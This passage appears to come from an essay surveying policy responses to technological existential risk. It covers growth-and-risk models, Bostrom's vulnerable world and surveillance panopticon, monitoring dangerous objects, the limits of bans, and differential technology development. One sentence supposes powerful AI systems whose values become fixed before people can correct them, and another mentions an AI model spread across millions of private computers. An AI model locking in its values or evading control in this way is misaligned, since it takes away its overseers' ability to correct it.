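- **Growth is even.** In an earlier version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) state their conclusion for a "sector-neutral" acceleration, one that doesn't favour dangerous fields over protective ones. In a discussion of the 2020 model, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader raised Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that extra computing power helps people build unsafe AI more than safe AI. If he is right, growth driven by computing is not neutral.
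- **Somebody buys the safety.** The Kuznets curve comes from a planner who makes good choices for everyone. Real governments compete, and each would prefer the others to pay. *The Economics of p(doom)* names lack of coordination as something that could prevent the fall in risk.
- **People can still change course.** *The Economics of p(doom)* also considers powerful AI systems whose values become fixed before anyone realises that consumption increases the danger. They might never choose to spend more on safety.

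In another version of the paper, Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024) accept that bad enough policy, or enough added risk from acceleration itself, would reverse their result. The uneven record of actual safety rules makes bad policy a serious possibility. Their model is a good argument against slowing all technology at once but a poor one against safety rules, because in the model risk falls partly when society sacrifices consumption for safety, and rules are one of the main ways to make a society do that.

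### Liberty

Some rules might work only if governments watched everybody. Bostrom considered four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restricting invention, changing people's motives, much stronger preventive policing, and much stronger global governance. He expected little from the first two. He thought stopping all invention would itself be an existential catastrophe. He roughly estimated that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilization would reduce the danger from easy mass destruction by only 5 or 10 percent, because with some weapons one such person could destroy it alone.

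Bostrom imagined a "high-tech panopticon" to show what intensive policing could look like. Everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyses the recordings, and officers intervene when something looks suspicious. He calculated that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of the world's output.

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis," Nick Bostrom described a "high-tech panopticon" that would monitor everyone, but he did not recommend building it. He argued that the possibility of a vulnerable world gives people one reason to strengthen policing and global governance, and he declined to judge whether it outweighs the reasons against. He acknowledged that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that a world government in the wrong hands might permanently end political progress. Still, he thought that if a single person could cause a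 pandemic that killed billions, it would be unacceptable for any country to lack the means to stop them, even if that country objected on privacy grounds.

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an online essay, argues that a world surveillance state could be as dangerous as the risks it was meant to reduce. States have carried out most of history's largest mass killings, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's people. A world surveillance state would have to crush dissent to survive. It would want nuclear weapons and powerful AI for itself, and it might suppress harmless inventions that threatened its rule. It might also fail to reduce the original risks, just as many existing governments subsidise fossil fuels when they could tax pollution.

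The essay's alternative is to let invention proceed quickly and broadly, so that protective technologies appear in time. Suppose there is one dangerous technology and one antidote. If inventors find them one at a time in random order, there is a 50 percent chance that the danger comes first. If many people work at once, they might find both together. The argument assumes that every danger has an antidote and that the antidote works quickly enough. Even a simultaneous discovery might come too late, because a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and administered, while a pathogen can spread as soon as it escapes.

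The essay also concedes that a moderate increase in the policing of nuclear weapons and similar technologies could remove some of the worst risks without a global state. Its critique is therefore a strong argument against the panopticon but a weak one against narrower measures, such as checking who orders smallpox DNA. Most current proposals are much more like these checks than like the panopticon.

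The blog post *Surveil things, not people* (Christiano, 2018) proposes a middle course for a future in which one person's share of the world's resources would be enough to destroy the world. Society would divide technology into "light" and "heavy". People could use light technology unmonitored. They could also own heavy technology, but nobody could have unmonitored access to it, and nobody could use it for mass destruction or to disable the monitoring.

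Monitoring dangerous objects protects private life much better than making everyone wear a camera. Nuclear inspectors already monitor uranium in a similar way, and the new American rules on DNA machines are a small step in the same direction. This approach works only if the dangerous thing is hard to make from ordinary materials. It would not have helped in Bostrom's thought experiment about bombs made from glass, metal and a battery, and it would do little about an AI model that had already spread to millions of private computers.

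Heavy surveillance may create some of the attackers it is supposed to catch. Ćirković suspects that totalitarian rule produces a good share of the people who would like to destroy civilization. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards kill her father. A novel is weak evidence, but the idea is plausible, and it is another reason to prefer monitoring uranium over people.

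### Bans leak

Some people think bans on technology are futile because somebody will always break them. Sandberg discusses a strong form of this view, Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture", which holds that people will eventually gain every important capability that technology makes possible unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. Sandberg's survey of past bans gives the conjecture some support, since none of them was completely effective.

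The table compares eight attempts. The results mostly follow Sandberg, and the other columns are rough judgments.

| Technology | Cost to develop | Demand or military value | Ease of checking | Result of restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very high | Very high | Fairly easy | Slow spread, to nine states |
| Chemical weapons | Moderate | Limited | Fairly easy | Largely effective, with some use |
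| Biological weapons | Fairly low | Uncertain | Hard | Little known use, but secret programmes |
| Blinding laser weapons | Moderate | Low | Moderate | Little interest, though dazzling weapons exist |
| Weather weapons | High | Low, because unreliable | Moderate | Never became useful |
| Human cloning | Moderate | Very low | Hard | No widespread use |
| Strong encryption | Very low | Very high | Very hard | US export controls failed |
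| Recreational drugs | Low | Very high | Hard | Widespread production and use |

Demand explains much of why some bans hold and others fail. Bans on cloning and blinding lasers held, but so few people wanted either that the bans may have made little difference. Encryption and drugs are cheap, popular and easy to hide, and the restrictions on them failed badly.

Nuclear weapons are the most encouraging case of restraint because governments wanted them so much. Restraint partly worked because a bomb needs rare materials and large plants, which inspectors can find, and because powerful countries put pressure on the others. Advanced AI chips have a similar bottleneck. Nielsen points out in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) that the Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing chips, so the United States could limit China's access by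 pressuring a single firm.

A ban that stops only careful people can be worse than no ban. Sandberg found that restrictions affect research and business more than they affect criminals. Decades of drug laws sharply reduced scientific research on the drugs, while smugglers kept innovating. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* gives the example of laser uranium enrichment, which could make fuel for power plants or bombs. A company such as GE would obey an international ban on it, but North Korea would not.

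Still, imperfect rules can be very useful. Nielsen compares them to the lock on a house, which doesn't stop a determined burglar but is worth having. They are especially useful against honest mistakes. Suppose 200 laboratories could each do an experiment that all of them would reject if they fully understood the danger, and each has a 1 percent chance of misjudging it. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

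1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%.

Sandberg calls this the unilateralist curse, after a paper he wrote with Bostrom and Thomas Douglas. If a permit rule left only 20 laboratories able to do the experiment, the chance would fall to about 18 percent. The rule would not prevent every such experiment, but it would make a disaster far less likely.

How many violations of a rule people can tolerate depends on the harm each one could do. A few smugglers of CFCs do only a little damage to the ozone layer. In a 2002 passage that Nielsen quotes, Bostrom warned that with self-replicating machines loose in nature "even a single breach could be terminal". A rule that some people break can only delay a danger like that, so someone has to build a defence in the meantime.

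### Speeding up the defences

Differential technology development aims to slow down dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, so that the protection arrives first. Sandberg imagines a history in which people invented vaccines before they crossed the oceans, which could have prevented the epidemics that Europeans brought to the Americas.

He distinguishes three kinds of helpful technology. Safety technologies change the dangerous thing itself, such as electronic locks that prevent a nuclear weapon from being armed without a code. Defensive technologies protect people without changing the dangerous thing. For example, encryption that resists quantum computers would protect secrets from future code-breaking. Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk. Solar power is the best success so far. Each time the total number of panels shipped doubled, the price per panel fell by about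 20 percent. At that rate, ten doublings would cut the price to about a tenth of its starting level (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11).

This approach avoids several objections to broad rules. It doesn't require monitoring the public, and researchers tend to welcome new funding but resist bans. It also makes unilateral action an advantage. If 200 funders consider a useful defence and 199 foolishly reject it, the last one can still pay for it.

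Defences that a government funds only help if people use them. The American armed forces resented the locks on nuclear weapons, and Sandberg reports that they may have deliberately set the codes to a row of zeros. For some dangers, such as a mirror bacterium, a good defence may take decades or never exist, so a government that only funded defences would be gambling that they would be ready before the danger arrived.

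The bigger difficulty is telling protective technologies from dangerous ones. Nielsen lists several technologies that informed people classify in opposite ways. Submarines that could retaliate after a nuclear attack threaten millions of people, but they also deter such attacks. Brain implants might help people keep up with AI, or help companies and governments control people. Geoengineering could limit global warming or disrupt the Indian monsoon. Even vaccines, the standard example of a defence, could help an army release a disease after vaccinating its own side.

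Opinions about which technologies are protective also change. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting. Nielsen suspects that few people today would call work on superintelligence protective, though he has come to think that using superintelligence for protection may be essential. Bostrom also listed surveillance as reducing risk, while Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default. A government that had funded everything on the 2002 list could have made some dangers worse.

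Nielsen recommends that independent people from different fields re-examine these classifications regularly. Sandberg thinks people can best judge a protective technology when it acts directly on the danger and has few other effects. Lamps that disinfect indoor air and better software for screening DNA orders meet that condition. A missile shield doesn't, because its effect depends on how rivals respond. A more capable general AI model doesn't either, because people can use it for almost anything.
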